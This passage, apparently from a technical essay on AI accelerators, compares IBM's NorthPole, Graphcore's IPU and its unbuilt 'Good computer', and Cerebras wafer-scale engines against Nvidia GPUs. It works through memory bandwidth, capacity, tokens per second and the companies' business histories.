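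The team measured IBM's Granite model with 8 billion weights of four bits each, and this time kept eight bits for the numbers passing between layers and the cache. The model took 84 chips: two for each of its 40 layers and four for the output. With 28 users and 2,048 tokens of context, each user received a token every 2.8 milliseconds, or 357 per second, and the chips together produced 10,341 tokens per second. SIGOPS reports 260 tokens per second for eight A100s running a model of similar size, which probably used higher precision.

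Memory capacity limited NorthPole's throughput here. The chips had bandwidth to spare, whereas a GPU serving many users is short of it. Each token passes through about 81 stages in sequence, and 28 users have at most 28 tokens in progress, so about two thirds of the chips are idle at any moment. More users would keep more chips busy, but their key-value caches don't fit in memory. When the researchers doubled the context to 4,096 tokens, they had to halve the number of users, and total output fell to 5,098 tokens per second.

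The servers also use power. The six that ran the model drew 10 kilowatts in total, while the budget for their 84 cards was 50 watts each, or 4.2 kilowatts. The whole installation used about 1 joule per token. The earlier test's figure of 42 tokens per joule covered only the cards, and that test used a smaller model and a fuller pipeline.

Larger models need more racks. DeBole and colleagues calculate that an OpenAI model with 120 billion weights would take 440 chips in two racks, and that one rack could hold a single copy of a 70-billion-weight model, but they report no measurements of either layout. The yardstick model, at one byte per weight, would fill 365 chips before any cache. If the chips took turns, as they mostly do with Granite, each token for one user would require reading 70 GB at 13 TB per second, which takes 5.4 milliseconds. That gives at most 186 tokens per second, fewer than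 the 274 from one Rubin GPU. Splitting each layer over the four or five chips that hold it would raise this limit, but the chips would have to synchronise more over the server's ordinary links.

DeBole and colleagues aim the system at small models tuned to particular jobs, which they argue will serve businesses better than the largest models. They connected the rack to watsonx, IBM's AI service. Preparing Granite for the chips still took up to two weeks of further training on eight H100s. The compressed model then averaged 56.8 on 19 benchmarks, compared with 56.4 for the original.

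### From the data centre to an aircraft

IBM has been slow to turn this research into products. After NorthPole's launch, The Next Platform found it odd that the company had not pushed its AI hardware harder during a shortage of AI chips. In November 2025, DeBole and colleagues still described NorthPole as a research prototype.

The US military has been the most consistent backer of IBM's brain-inspired chips. Modha, in *About Me*, puts the Defense Department's funding at more than $225 million since 2008 and counts more than 100 users of NorthPole. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *NorthPole AI Processor Flight Testing* describes a trial aboard a radar aircraft over Cape Cod, in which NorthPole picked out test vehicles on the ground as fast as the sensors delivered images, using much less power than other commercial AI processors. Modha publicised the trial in June 2026, left IBM the following month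 after leading the project for 22 years, and in August founded a startup that has not yet announced a product.

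## Graphcore's Good computer: a machine announced as larger than the brain

IBM aimed NorthPole at small models because every weight has to fit in the chip's own memory. The British company Graphcore built chips with a similar limit, yet in March 2022 it announced a computer for models with more weights than the human brain has synapses. It named the machine the Good computer, after the mathematician I. J. "Jack" Good. Graphcore promised to deliver it by 2024, but no customer ever received one.

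Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles, who founded Graphcore in 2016, were thinking about the brain from early on. *In fierce AI race, everybody wants this new human-like chip* (Carr, 2019) describes Knowles sketching parts of the brain on a whiteboard and hoping to approximate neurons and synapses in a processor. However, the processor they built does not use spikes and runs the same kinds of neural network as a GPU.

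### How the IPU works

Graphcore calls its chip the Intelligence Processing Unit, or IPU. The second generation, from 2020, has 1,472 cores. *Parendi* (2024), a study that used IPUs to simulate chip designs, explains that each core can read only its own 624 KB of SRAM, which adds up to about 900 MB across the chip. The cores share no memory or cache, so they exchange data by sending messages. Each core runs its own programs, up to six at a time, whereas a GPU's arithmetic units work in large groups that all follow the same instruction.

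The cores work in rounds, which *Bundle Adjustment on a Graph Processor* (2020) describes in three phases. First, every core computes with the data in its own memory. Then the cores synchronise by waiting for the slowest one to finish. Finally, they exchange data.

The network that carries the messages, called the exchange, connects every core to every other. Reading a core's memory always takes the same time, according to *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022), so the compiler can work out when each result will be ready. It uses this to plan the traffic in advance, so messages don't compete for the same wires.

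A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons has 16.8 million weights, or about 11,400 per core. Each core keeps its own block of weights, receives the inputs for that block, multiplies and adds, and sends partial sums to the cores that will complete them. One overloaded core delays the other 1,471, so the software has to divide the work evenly.

*Dissecting the Graphcore IPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking* (Jia, Tillman and colleagues, 2019) measured the first IPU, which had 1,216 cores and about 300 MB of memory. The researchers worked at the investment firm Citadel and received no money from Graphcore, though the company lent them the system and checked their manuscript for mistakes. A core could read its own memory in about 4 nanoseconds, and a message to another core took at most 165 nanoseconds. When all the cores sent data to random destinations on the chip, they transferred a total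 of 7.7 TB per second. Two chips on the same board could exchange only 0.108 TB per second, about a seventieth as much.

The gap remained in Bow, the 2022 version of the second-generation chip. Graphcore's slides list 65 TB per second for its memory and 11 TB per second between cores. Its links to other chips carry 0.32 TB per second in total, so Bow can read its memory about 200 times as fast as it can exchange data with other chips. For a Rubin GPU, the ratio is about six.

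### The case for direct messages

In *What links brains, worms and parallel processors for AI?*, Toon (2017) argued that GPUs were close to the limits of their design. A GPU advertised as having 3,000 cores had a few tens of processors, each sending one stream of instructions to 32 or 64 arithmetic units. This design suited images, but he thought AI models were better described as graphs, networks of points with many irregular connections. Smaller, independent processors would handle graphs more efficiently, but a chip would need thousands of them. They would slow each other down if they all communicated through shared memory, as a GPU's processors did.

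His main evidence came from wiring. In the 1960s E. F. Rent, a researcher at IBM, found a rule for the number of connections T that a block of circuitry with C components needs at its edge:

T = t × C^p,

where t and p are constants and p is usually between 0.5 and 0.8. With p = 0.8, a block with 100 times as many components needs 40 times as many connections, while the edge of a flat chip with 100 times the area is only 10 times as long. Toon pointed to similar patterns in the human brain and in the nervous system of a nematode worm, and to an estimate that communication takes up 77 percent of the human brain's volume. He concluded that the connections between processors mattered as much as the processors.

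The argument is strongest for irregular networks. Jia and colleagues explain that an IPU core loses no speed when it reads scattered addresses or runs a different program from its neighbours, both of which slow a GPU. But the matrices in a language model are regular, and a GPU can read them from memory in order. For these models, the IPU's main advantage is that it keeps the weights in SRAM. Reading that SRAM takes about 1 picojoule per byte according to *Bundle Adjustment on a Graph Processor*, while Ma and Patterson estimate about 24 for HBM4.

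Rent's rule also applies to the edge of the chip. A model too large for one IPU has to use the slow links between chips, and most models that interested AI companies soon outgrew a single IPU.

### What Graphcore promised

Toon and Knowles (2022), in *Graphcore announces roadmap to Ultra Intelligence AI Supercomputer*, promised a machine that could do more than 10 exaflops, or 10 quintillion operations per second. It would have up to 4 petabytes of memory, with a bandwidth of more than 10 petabytes per second, and support models with 500 trillion weights. They expected it to cost about $120 million. According to AIwire's *Graphcore Announces Wafer-on-Wafer IPU, ‘Good’ Computer*, it would contain 8,192 IPUs of a generation after Bow, and Graphcore intended to sell it to several customers. Cerebras had announced its own plans for "brain-scale" models the year before.

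Bow's designers bonded a second piece of silicon to the processor to steady the power supply, which let the chip run up to 40 percent faster. This was meant to prepare for the next generation, in which they planned to stack processing circuits in the same way.

The Next Platform's *Graphcore Goes Full 3D With AI Chips* describes the 4 petabytes as on-chip memory, but that is very unlikely. It would mean about 490 GB for each IPU, more than 500 times what Bow has. The announced bandwidth is also too low for on-chip memory, since 8,192 Bow chips would already read their SRAM at 530 petabytes per second. Most of the 4 petabytes must have been slower memory outside the processors. Bow systems also had such memory, up to 250 GB for every four IPUs.

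Dividing the promised totals by 8,192 shows how different the new machine would have been from Graphcore's earlier ones:

| Per chip | Bow IPU, on-chip memory | Good computer, as announced | Rubin GPU, HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.9 GB | 490 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 65 TB/s | 1.2 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Time to read the whole memory | 0.014 ms | 400 ms | 15 ms |
| Operations per second | 0.35 quadrillion | 1.2 quadrillion | 17.5 quadrillion (one-byte) |
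| Operations possible per byte read | 5 | 1,000 | 910 |

The last row is the ratio P/B from the roofline model. The Good computer would have hit the same memory wall as a GPU when using its main memory. The chips' own SRAM would have helped only with data that a program used many times before replacing it. Graphcore had based its case on the GPU's slow external memory, but it also needed external memory to hold a brain-sized model.

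### Counting weights and synapses

In 1965, Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent" machine that would surpass the human brain, a stronger aim than AGI. Knowles told reporters that Graphcore didn't know exactly what such a machine would need but could make some guesses. The brain has about 100 billion neurons and hundreds of trillions of synapses, while the largest neural networks of 2022 had about a trillion weights. Scaling up by another factor of 100 to 1,000 would produce a machine whose information capacity "clearly exceeds the human brain and therefore potentially unlocks ultra-intelligent AI". The Next Platform reports that Toon considered synapses roughly analogous to weights. In a talk the following month, *Computing for Ultra-Intelligence*, Knowles (2022) called passing the brain's synapse count a "meaningful milestone".

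Experience with language models made this seem plausible. According to Graphcore's *Huge “foundation models” are turbo-charging AI progress*, a press article that the company republished, many researchers had expected adding weights to bring diminishing returns. But models kept improving as they grew from the 110 million weights of BERT, a 2018 language model, to more than a trillion. This trend was a good reason to build larger models, but it isn't evidence that anything special happens at 100 trillion weights.

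The brain's synapse count is also too uncertain to serve as a target. Olin-Ammentorp's estimate is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, so a model with 500 trillion weights could have anywhere from half to five times as many weights as a brain has synapses. Estimates of the brain's stored information also differ. Cannell's 125 TB is a thirty-second of the Good computer's memory, while Byrnes's upper limit of about 100 GB fits in one GPU. In operations per second, a single Bow chip was already within the brain's estimated range of 70 trillion to 700 trillion.

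Training would have been a bigger difficulty. A program needs about two operations per weight to process a token and about four more to work out the corrections. If each word counts as one token, training all 500 trillion weights on the 100 billion words that Cannell attributes to GPT-3 would take

6 × 500 trillion × 100 billion ÷ 10 quintillion per second = 30 million seconds,

or almost a year at full speed. But GPT-3 had only 175 billion weights. With the same amount of text per weight, the larger model would need 290 trillion words, and the training would take about 2,700 years.

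There are two ways around this problem. A larger network might learn much more from each word, as Cannell believes the brain does. Learning from the 10 billion words that he attributes to an older person would take the Good computer only 35 days. Alternatively, each word could pass through only a small part of the network, as in a mixture of experts. Toon and Knowles praised Good for predicting machines with sparse connections, so they may have had this in mind. Either way, ultra-intelligence would have depended on a training method as well as the number of weights.

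### How many Rubin racks would match it

A Vera Rubin rack, with 72 GPUs, is a useful comparison for what Graphcore promised in 2022:

| | Good computer | One Vera Rubin rack | Racks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10 quintillion | 1.26 quintillion (one-byte) | 7.9 |
| Memory bandwidth | 10 PB/s | 1.38 PB/s | 7.2 |
| Storage for 500 trillion one-byte weights | 500 TB | 20.7 TB | 24 |
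| Total memory | 4,000 TB | 20.7 TB | 193 |

Eight racks would therefore match both the arithmetic speed and the memory bandwidth. At Nvidia's earlier rating of 1.6 petabytes per second per rack, seven would be enough for the memory bandwidth. The arithmetic is harder to compare because The Next Platform assumed that Graphcore was counting two-byte operations. GPUs usually do these at half the one-byte speed or less, so on that assumption matching the arithmetic would take at least 16 racks.

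The Good computer's 4 petabytes of memory would provide 8 bytes for each of 500 trillion weights. That is generous for running a model, but training also has to store corrections to the weights and averages of earlier corrections. Matching this capacity in HBM would take about 13,900 Rubin GPUs, which would have 27 times the Good computer's bandwidth. The comparison leaves out the ordinary memory attached to a rack's host processors, which could hold some of the data at lower speed.

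A cluster of that size is not unusual. VentureBeat's *Graphcore unveils next generation AI chips and plans for powerful supercomputer* mentions a 10,000-GPU machine that Microsoft had announced two years earlier, mainly for OpenAI. The price Graphcore promised was more remarkable, at about $14,600 per IPU, including memory and the rest of the system. A system of 16 Bow chips cost just under $150,000, or about $9,400 per chip, so each new chip would have had to provide over three times the arithmetic and several times the external memory for about 55% more money.

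### The IPU against GPUs

Jia and colleagues compared the first IPU with Nvidia's V100 on matrix multiplication. The IPU clearly outperformed the V100 with four-byte numbers. With two-byte inputs and four-byte totals, a less demanding format that suits training neural networks, neither chip was clearly better. The tests covered basic operations rather than complete AI models, and the IPU's advantage held only while the data fitted in its memory.

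Graphcore's own results were more favourable. The company reported that 16 Bow chips trained EfficientNet-B4, an image classifier, in 14.1 hours, a fifth of the time that a system with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs needed. The Nvidia system cost twice as much. Per chip, Bow was about 2.5 times as fast. But Graphcore chose the test, and EfficientNet uses many small filters that a GPU's wide groups of arithmetic units handle poorly. The Decoder's *Graphcore unveils new AI chip and "ultra-intelligence computer"* reports that Graphcore had announced its first benchmark win over Nvidia in December 2021, while Nvidia still had the highest performance per chip.

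Language models outgrew the memory of a single IPU. BERT's weights take up 220 MB at two bytes each, so they fit in the SRAM of one first-generation chip. GPT-3's weights take up 350 GB and would fill about 390 second-generation chips, which would have to communicate over links much slower than the exchange. Graphcore said in 2020 that customers could connect enough of these chips to reach 16 exaflops, which *New horsepower for neural nets* called "a hefty claim".

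The IPU still had promise for generating text quickly. The yardstick model would fill about 78 Bow chips. If the chips worked in turn, reading 70 GB at 65 TB per second would take 1.1 milliseconds, allowing at most about 930 tokens per second for one user, compared with 274 on one Rubin GPU. The 78 chips would have cost about $730,000 at 2022 prices, and each additional user's key-value cache would have needed more than one extra chip. Few customers needed such speed in 2022, before models wrote long chains of reasoning.

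### Why the company ran out of money

Graphcore lost $205 million before tax in 2022 on sales of $2.7 million, according to Morningstar's *Bristol-based AI chipmaker Graphcore bought by SoftBank*. Those sales would pay for about 18 of its 16-chip systems, and one Good computer would have cost 44 times the year's sales.

The company blamed a weak economy for lower demand. It closed its branches in Norway, Japan and South Korea and cut staff in Britain and the United States. Tweakers' *Britse AI-chipfabrikant Graphcore wordt overgenomen door SoftBank* also mentions that a deal with Microsoft, Graphcore's first customer, failed and that Graphcore withdrew from China because of American export rules. Tom's Hardware's *Softbank takes over AI processor designer Graphcore* reports that Toon blamed a lack of investment. The company had raised about $700 million, a large sum for a start-up but much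 less than Nvidia could spend.

In *Graphcore’s IPU doing well at SoftBank*, Peddie considers the chip's design sound and attributes the failure to Nvidia's established software, CUDA, and the cost of moving existing programs to another system. Toon had already written in 2017 that a new kind of processor would be useless unless it was easy to program. Graphcore supported the common AI tools through its own software, Poplar, but customers still had to trust a small supplier with work that already ran on Nvidia's chips.

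Peddie puts too little blame on the hardware. By 2022 the models attracting the most money were hundreds of times too large for one IPU, and a customer training them would have lost much of the chip's advantage because of the links between chips. Software and funding probably explain why Graphcore sold so few chips for smaller models, where its test results were good.

The Good computer is a different case, because nothing in its specification was physically impossible. But it needed a new chip, and Graphcore was short of the money to develop one. In 2022, Toon said the company was "already working full speed on this", according to Flaherty in *Graphcore boosts AI performance to exascale with wafer on wafer technology*. Peddie still lists Bow as Graphcore's most recent commercial chip, and the Good computer required a later generation, so Graphcore can't have delivered it as announced.

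### Graphcore under SoftBank

The Japanese investment group SoftBank bought Graphcore in July 2024. The companies did not disclose the price, and estimates range from $400 million (Tom's Hardware) to more than $600 million (ITPro, *Beleaguered AI chip firm Graphcore acquired by SoftBank*). Investors had valued Graphcore at $2.77 billion in 2020. In *Graphcore joins SoftBank Group to build next generation of AI compute* (Toon, 2024), a SoftBank manager called new chips "essential in the AGI journey".

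*SoftBank Injects $450M Into Graphcore as AI Hardware Push Deepens* (Hawley, 2026) reports that SoftBank paid $457 million for a single new Graphcore share in April 2026. Graphcore opened an engineering campus in Bengaluru, India, where it plans to invest up to £1 billion over ten years. Peddie writes that Graphcore is developing a chip called Izanagi with Ampere, another SoftBank company, for SoftBank's data centres. Design & Reuse describes Graphcore's involvement as likely but unconfirmed.

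Toon left in July 2026. In his farewell, *Graphcore Co-Founder and Executive Chair, Nigel Toon, steps down* (Toon, 2026), he wrote that the company had almost 1,000 employees and that many of its ideas, including dense matrix units and large on-chip memory, had since appeared in GPUs. He did not mention the Good computer. His claim that Graphcore led the way is only partly right, since Nvidia's V100 had matrix units in 2017, a year before Graphcore shipped its first chip.

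Newer British companies are trying other ways to bring memory closer to the processor. According to Harold (2026), in *Europe's AI chip moment*, Fractile plans to place custom DRAM, the denser kind of memory used in HBM, directly above its computing circuits. That could ease the memory shortage that limited the IPU. Fractile raised $720 million in November 2026, slightly more than Graphcore raised in its eight years as an independent company, and plans to have its first commercial chips in 2027.

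## Cerebras: a whole wafer as one processor

Graphcore's chips lost much of their advantage when a model spread over several of them, because the links between chips were far slower than the memory inside. Cerebras Systems avoids this problem by making the chip bigger. Factories print processors on silicon discs called wafers, 300 millimetres across, and normally cut each one into dozens of chips. Cerebras keeps a 21.5-centimetre square of the wafer whole and uses it as a single processor, the Wafer-Scale Engine. Cerebras introduced the first in 2019 and the third, the WSE-3, in 2024. In August 2026 it announced the CS-4, a rack holding three WSE-3 wafers that run at twice the original clock speed.

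### Wiring across the cuts

Chip-making equipment prints a wafer by repeating one pattern that can cover at most 858 square millimetres. Each copy is called a die. The factory leaves narrow strips between the dies, called scribe lines, where a saw normally cuts the wafer into chips. Kundu, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with NVIDIA GPU-Based Systems*, explain that Cerebras and its manufacturer, TSMC, run wires across these strips instead of cutting along them. The WSE-3 consists of 84 identical dies in a 12-by-7 grid. The wires between them are so short that cores on either side of a scribe line can exchange data as fast as cores within one die.

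Each core has its own small memory and a router that passes messages to its neighbours. Graphcore's exchange linked every core directly to every other, which would be impractical with 900,000 cores. On the wafer, a message to a distant core has to pass through many routers, and SIGOPS estimates that reading a distant core's memory takes about 1,000 times as long as reading a core's own. On the second-generation wafer, a router could also distinguish only 32 destinations. Software therefore has to keep related data in neighbouring cores.

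### Spare cores

Every wafer has defects. Kundu and colleagues assume one per 1,000 square millimetres, or about 46 on a WSE-3. If a single defect ruined the processor, practically no wafer would work. Trilogy Systems, co-founded by the computer designer Gene Amdahl, tried to build a mainframe from wafer-scale chips in the 1980s but could not overcome the technical obstacles. Cerebras can't leave out faulty dies the way DarwinWafer's designers do.

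Cerebras makes each core so small that losing one has almost no effect. A WSE-3 core takes up 0.05 square millimetres, so 46 defects disable a little over 2 square millimetres. The equivalent block of an Nvidia H100 measures about 6 square millimetres, and Kundu and colleagues calculate that defects could disable 361 square millimetres across a wafer of 72 H100s. The calculation excludes SRAM, which fills about half the Cerebras wafer and needs its own spare circuits.

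In *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, the SemiAnalysis chip analysts Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) report that each wafer has 970,000 cores and that Cerebras switches on 900,000 of them. For each batch of wafers, the company orders new masks (the stencils that print a chip's patterns) for the upper layers of wiring, to route the wires around faulty cores. As a result, nearly every wafer ends up in a working machine. According to SIGOPS, the driver software also remaps the connections, so programmers see a grid with no gaps.

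### Power and cooling

A WSE-3 draws about 25 kilowatts at roughly one volt, or more than 20,000 amperes. Cerebras feeds this current through the wafer's face from 84 converters, one for each die. If it entered at the wafer's edge, resistance would leave the cores in the middle with too little voltage.

The wafer produces about 54 watts of heat per square centimetre. An H100 produces more, so the main difficulty is the wafer's size. Silicon and circuit boards expand at different rates as they warm up, and over 21.5 centimetres the mismatch would crack an ordinary package. Cerebras clamps the wafer between a flexible connector and a polished, water-cooled copper plate, so the layers can slide against each other. The system needs nearly three times as much water flow per kilowatt as Nvidia's current racks, and the water has to enter at about 21 °C, while Nvidia's racks accept water as warm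 as 45 °C. Cerebras's data centre in Oklahoma therefore has a large chiller plant.

These arrangements cost much more than the silicon. Xie and colleagues estimate that TSMC charges about $20,000 for a wafer, while the parts for a CS-3 (the system that houses one WSE-3) and a companion server cost about $450,000 in total.

### The third-generation wafer and the CS-4

The CS-4 uses the existing WSE-3 chip at a higher clock speed. *Cerebras Built a Chip the Size of a Dinner Plate* (Gear Live, 2026) reports that Cerebras raised the clock from about 1.4 to 2.8 gigahertz and renamed the chip the WSE-3 Turbo. The faster clock nearly doubles the power the chip needs. To deliver that power, Cerebras placed the final power converters half a millimetre from the wafer, compared with about 50 millimetres in a GPU system, according to *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (Cerebras, 2026). *Cerebras's Next Generation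 CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) estimates that a rack draws 125 to 135 kilowatts.

Cerebras advertises 125 quadrillion operations per second for the WSE-3 and 250 quadrillion for the Turbo. These numbers assume that seven of every eight multiplications involve a zero and that the cores can skip them. Language models rarely offer so many zeros, so the table uses one eighth of the advertised figures:

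| Per processor | Rubin GPU | WSE-3 | WSE-3 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 288 GB (HBM) | 44 GB (SRAM) | 44 GB (SRAM) |
| Memory bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 21,000 TB/s | 43,200 TB/s |
| Time to read the whole memory | 15 ms | 0.0021 ms | 0.001 ms |
| One-byte operations per second | 17.5 quadrillion | 15.6 quadrillion | 31 quadrillion |
| Operations possible per byte read | 910 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
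| Bandwidth to other processors | 3 TB/s | 0.15 TB/s | 0.3 TB/s |

A Rubin GPU uses about a twenty-seventh as much silicon as a WSE-3 and does slightly more arithmetic per second. The WSE-3's advantage is its memory bandwidth, which is about 1,100 times the Rubin GPU's.

Comparisons that use the advertised arithmetic speed overstate the wafer's advantage. Kundu and colleagues found that a rack with two CS-3 systems had nearly eight times the 16-bit speed of a rack with 32 H100s, for about the same space and power. They used Cerebras's figure of 125 quadrillion operations per second for each wafer, which assumes the wafer can skip zeros. With no zeros to skip, the two wafers do 31 quadrillion operations per second and the 32 GPUs do 32 quadrillion.

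### The yardstick model on two wafers

The yardstick model's 70 GB of weights fit on two wafers, which together hold 88 GB. Each WSE-3 can read its half in 1.7 microseconds, and each Turbo in 0.8, while one Rubin GPU needs 3,646 microseconds to read all the weights. By the roofline model, compute limits the speed instead of memory bandwidth, because the yardstick model performs two operations for each byte it reads and a WSE-3 can do only 0.74 operations in the time it takes to read one byte.

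The wafers still cannot produce a token every few microseconds, because a token has to go through the layers in order. If the model has 80 layers, each layer's weights occupy about a fortieth of a wafer, and only the cores that hold them can work on that layer. Those cores do about 0.39 quadrillion operations per second, and one layer takes 1.75 billion operations:

1.75 billion ÷ 0.39 quadrillion per second ≈ 4.5 microseconds per layer,

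or about 360 microseconds for all 80 layers. One user could therefore get at most about 2,800 tokens per second, or 5,600 on the Turbo. Messages between cores would lower these figures. Using more wafers than the weights require would raise them, because each layer would then have more cores. Xie, Nanos and Kan report that Cerebras spread a real 70-billion-weight model over four wafers, which also left room for two-byte weights.

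The limit of 2,800 tokens per second is ten times that of a single Rubin GPU but only slightly above the 2,440 that Davies and colleagues' formula gives for a rack of 72. In practice, GPUs fall much further short of such limits than the wafer does. SIGOPS describes WaferLLM, a research program that ran a model with 8 billion weights on the second-generation wafer at 2,700 tokens per second. That is about ten times the speed of eight A100 GPUs, which are from the same manufacturing generation. The wafer produced 2.2 times as many tokens per unit of energy as the eight GPUs, but slightly fewer than a single A100.

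At 2,700 tokens per second, each token took 370 microseconds, although the wafer could have read all the weights in less than one microsecond. Nearly all the time was spent on arithmetic and on messages between cores.

### Little memory and narrow links

The wafer eases the shortage of memory bandwidth but is short of memory capacity. Two wafers holding the yardstick model's weights have 18 GB left for key-value caches, enough for 13 users with conversations of about 4,000 tokens. A single conversation of 128,000 tokens needs a 43 GB cache and so would require a third wafer. One Rubin GPU can hold the same model and the caches for five conversations of that length.

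Newer manufacturing will not add much SRAM. The first wafer had 18 GB and the second 40 GB. The third has 44 GB, only 10 percent more, although its transistor count rose by about half. Xie and colleagues explain that SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking, and that TSMC's most common 3-nanometre process makes them no smaller than the 5-nanometre process used for the WSE-3. Logic and memory already fill the whole wafer, so more SRAM would mean fewer cores.

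When a model needs more than one wafer, data travels between them over links that carry only 150 GB per second, or 300 on the Turbo. A WSE-3 can read its memory about 140,000 times as fast as it can send data to another wafer. For Graphcore's Bow chip the ratio was about 200, and for a Rubin GPU it is about six.

The wafer's external links are slow because of how the wafer is made. Every die has to carry the same pattern, or the wires across the scribe lines won't meet. High-speed link circuits are useful only at the edge of the wafer, but the factory would have to print them on every die. Of the 84 dies, 50 lie in the interior, where these circuits would take up space and obstruct the network between the cores. Xie and colleagues calculate that Nvidia fits about 130 times as much link bandwidth into each millimetre of a chip's edge as Cerebras does.

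### Streaming weights and spreading layers

Cerebras has two ways of running a model too large for one wafer, and descriptions of its machines often confuse them.

In weight streaming, which Cerebras uses for training, the weights stay in an external memory unit called MemoryX. The unit sends one layer's weights to the wafer, the wafer applies them to a large batch of text, and the next layer's weights replace them. MemoryX then sends the layers again in reverse order while the wafer calculates corrections to the weights. With several wafers, each receives the same weights but different text, and the system adds up their corrections. The capacity of the external memory limits the size of the model, and the number of wafers determines the training speed.

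Streaming works for training because the chip uses each weight for many tokens before replacing it. A WSE-3 can do about 104,000 operations in the time one byte takes to arrive over its links. With one-byte weights and two operations per weight per token, a batch of 52,000 tokens would keep the arithmetic circuits busy. When writing text for one user, the chip would have to stream in all the weights again for each token. The yardstick model's 70 GB would take 0.47 seconds to stream in, so the user would get about two tokens per second, compared with 274 from one Rubin GPU.

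For inference, Cerebras therefore spreads the layers over several wafers and keeps the weights in SRAM. Each wafer runs a token through its layers and sends the results to the next wafer. This requires very little bandwidth. At two bytes per number, the output of a layer with 4,096 neurons is 8 KB, which takes about 0.05 microseconds to send. Each transfer also has a fixed delay of about 5 microseconds on the CS-3 and 2 or 3 on the CS-4. GPUs that split every layer between them have to synchronise several times per layer, while a chain of wafers passes results on only once per wafer.

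Like the NorthPole rack, the chain is inefficient with few users. A chain of 20 wafers needs at least 20 users at once, and their key-value caches have to fit in the same SRAM as the weights. Xie and colleagues point out that this undermines the wafer's main attraction, high speed with few users.

Kundu and colleagues describe streaming the weights as the wafer's normal way of working, and list one WSE-3 as enough for a model with 10 trillion weights. They acknowledge that this count is based only on memory capacity. With two-byte weights, streaming the model through the wafer once would take more than two minutes. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), Cerebras's account of its current inference service, instead describes keeping the weights on the wafers.

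### Brain-scale claims and the Sandia test

In August 2021, Cerebras claimed that weight streaming would let one of its second-generation systems, given enough external memory, support a model with 120 trillion weights. It compared this with the roughly 100 trillion synapses in a human brain and called the result "brain-scale" AI. Like Graphcore's 500 trillion weights, the number described how much the machine could store. At one byte each, 120 trillion weights would take 13 minutes to pass once over the links of a CS-3, whereas Cannell estimates that the brain can access its whole memory many times per second.

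In December 2024, Cerebras (2024) announced that researchers at Sandia National Laboratories had begun training a model with a trillion weights on a single CS-3. The weights were stored in a 55 TB external memory built from ordinary server memory chips. The model's errors fell during the first training steps. The researchers then moved to 16 systems without changing the program, and training ran 15.3 times as fast.

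The test showed that one machine can hold and update a trillion weights, and that a programmer doesn't have to divide the model by hand, which is real work on a GPU cluster. But the announcement gives no time per step, and the researchers did not finish training a model. A rough estimate shows how far off that was. With as much text per weight as GPT-3 had, a trillion weights need about 570 billion words. If every word uses every weight, training takes

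6 × 1 trillion × 570 billion ÷ 15.6 quadrillion per second ≈ 220 million seconds,

or seven years on one CS-3 at full speed. Sixteen systems with the measured speed-up would need about five and a half months. The comparison in the announcement, that such training normally takes thousands of GPUs, therefore concerns memory more than computing. Thousands of GPUs are also there to finish the job in weeks.

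### Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens per second

Cerebras's business has since shifted from training models towards running them for other companies. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that ran on Cerebras wafers at up to 2,000 tokens per second. Xie, Nanos and Kan described it as a fine-tuned version of a much smaller model, with 120 billion weights, and argued in May that Cerebras could serve only fairly small models economically.

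Later that month Cerebras began serving Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured 981 tokens per second. VentureBeat (2026) reports that this was 6.7 times the speed of the fastest GPU-based cloud service (about 146 tokens per second) and 23 times the median. A typical programming request, with 10,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, took 5.6 seconds on Cerebras and 163.7 seconds on Moonshot's own service.

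Kimi ran on about 20 CS-3 systems. Its four-bit weights take up 500 GB, which would fill 12 wafers, so the other eight could hold caches and working data. Kimi is a mixture of experts and sends each token through only 32 billion of its weights. Cerebras puts all of a layer's experts on one wafer, so the heavy traffic between them never uses the slow links between wafers. Crossing between 20 wafers takes about 0.1 milliseconds, a tenth of the time per token.

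Cerebras also used speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. GPU services can do this too.

The 6.7-fold lead is over commercial services whose operators chose their speeds, so it is weaker evidence about the limits of GPUs. Kimi's 32 billion active weights take up 16 GB, which one Rubin GPU can read in 0.8 milliseconds. Two Rubin GPUs could hold the whole model and, in theory, give a single user about 1,200 tokens per second, but operators prefer to serve large batches. Cerebras offered Kimi only to selected business customers, and a company director told VentureBeat that serving it left no room for several other large models.

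### GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast

On 13 August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a faster service for GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model. Ultrafast runs on Cerebras wafers and produces up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the speed of the standard service, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. Only selected customers had access. In May, Xie, Nanos and Kan had predicted that a model with more than a trillion weights and a very long context would run below 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras, and 750 fits that forecast. In an August article, they expected OpenAI to limit Sol on Cerebras to 256,000 tokens of context instead of the full million, to save memory.

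Cerebras tested the service on GDPval, a set of tasks from professional work such as writing legal briefs and building financial models. On 31 July it ran the standard and Ultrafast versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, both at medium reasoning effort in OpenAI's Codex software. Er reports that Ultrafast finished the tasks 5.6 times as fast with no loss of quality. Because both runs used the same model, this is the best available evidence of the wafers' effect on whole tasks, though Cerebras was testing its own product.

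A speed-up of 5.6 is much less than 14 because an agent does more than write tokens. It also runs programs, opens files and waits for other systems. If writing really became 14 times as fast and everything else stayed the same, writing must have taken a fraction f of the original time such that

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/14) = 5.6,

which gives f ≈ 0.88. The other 12 percent of the original time now makes up almost two thirds of what remains. Even a machine that wrote tokens instantly could therefore finish these tasks only about 8.7 times as fast as the standard service, unless the other steps became faster too. The result is approximate because 14 is the highest speed-up OpenAI claims and the average may have been lower.

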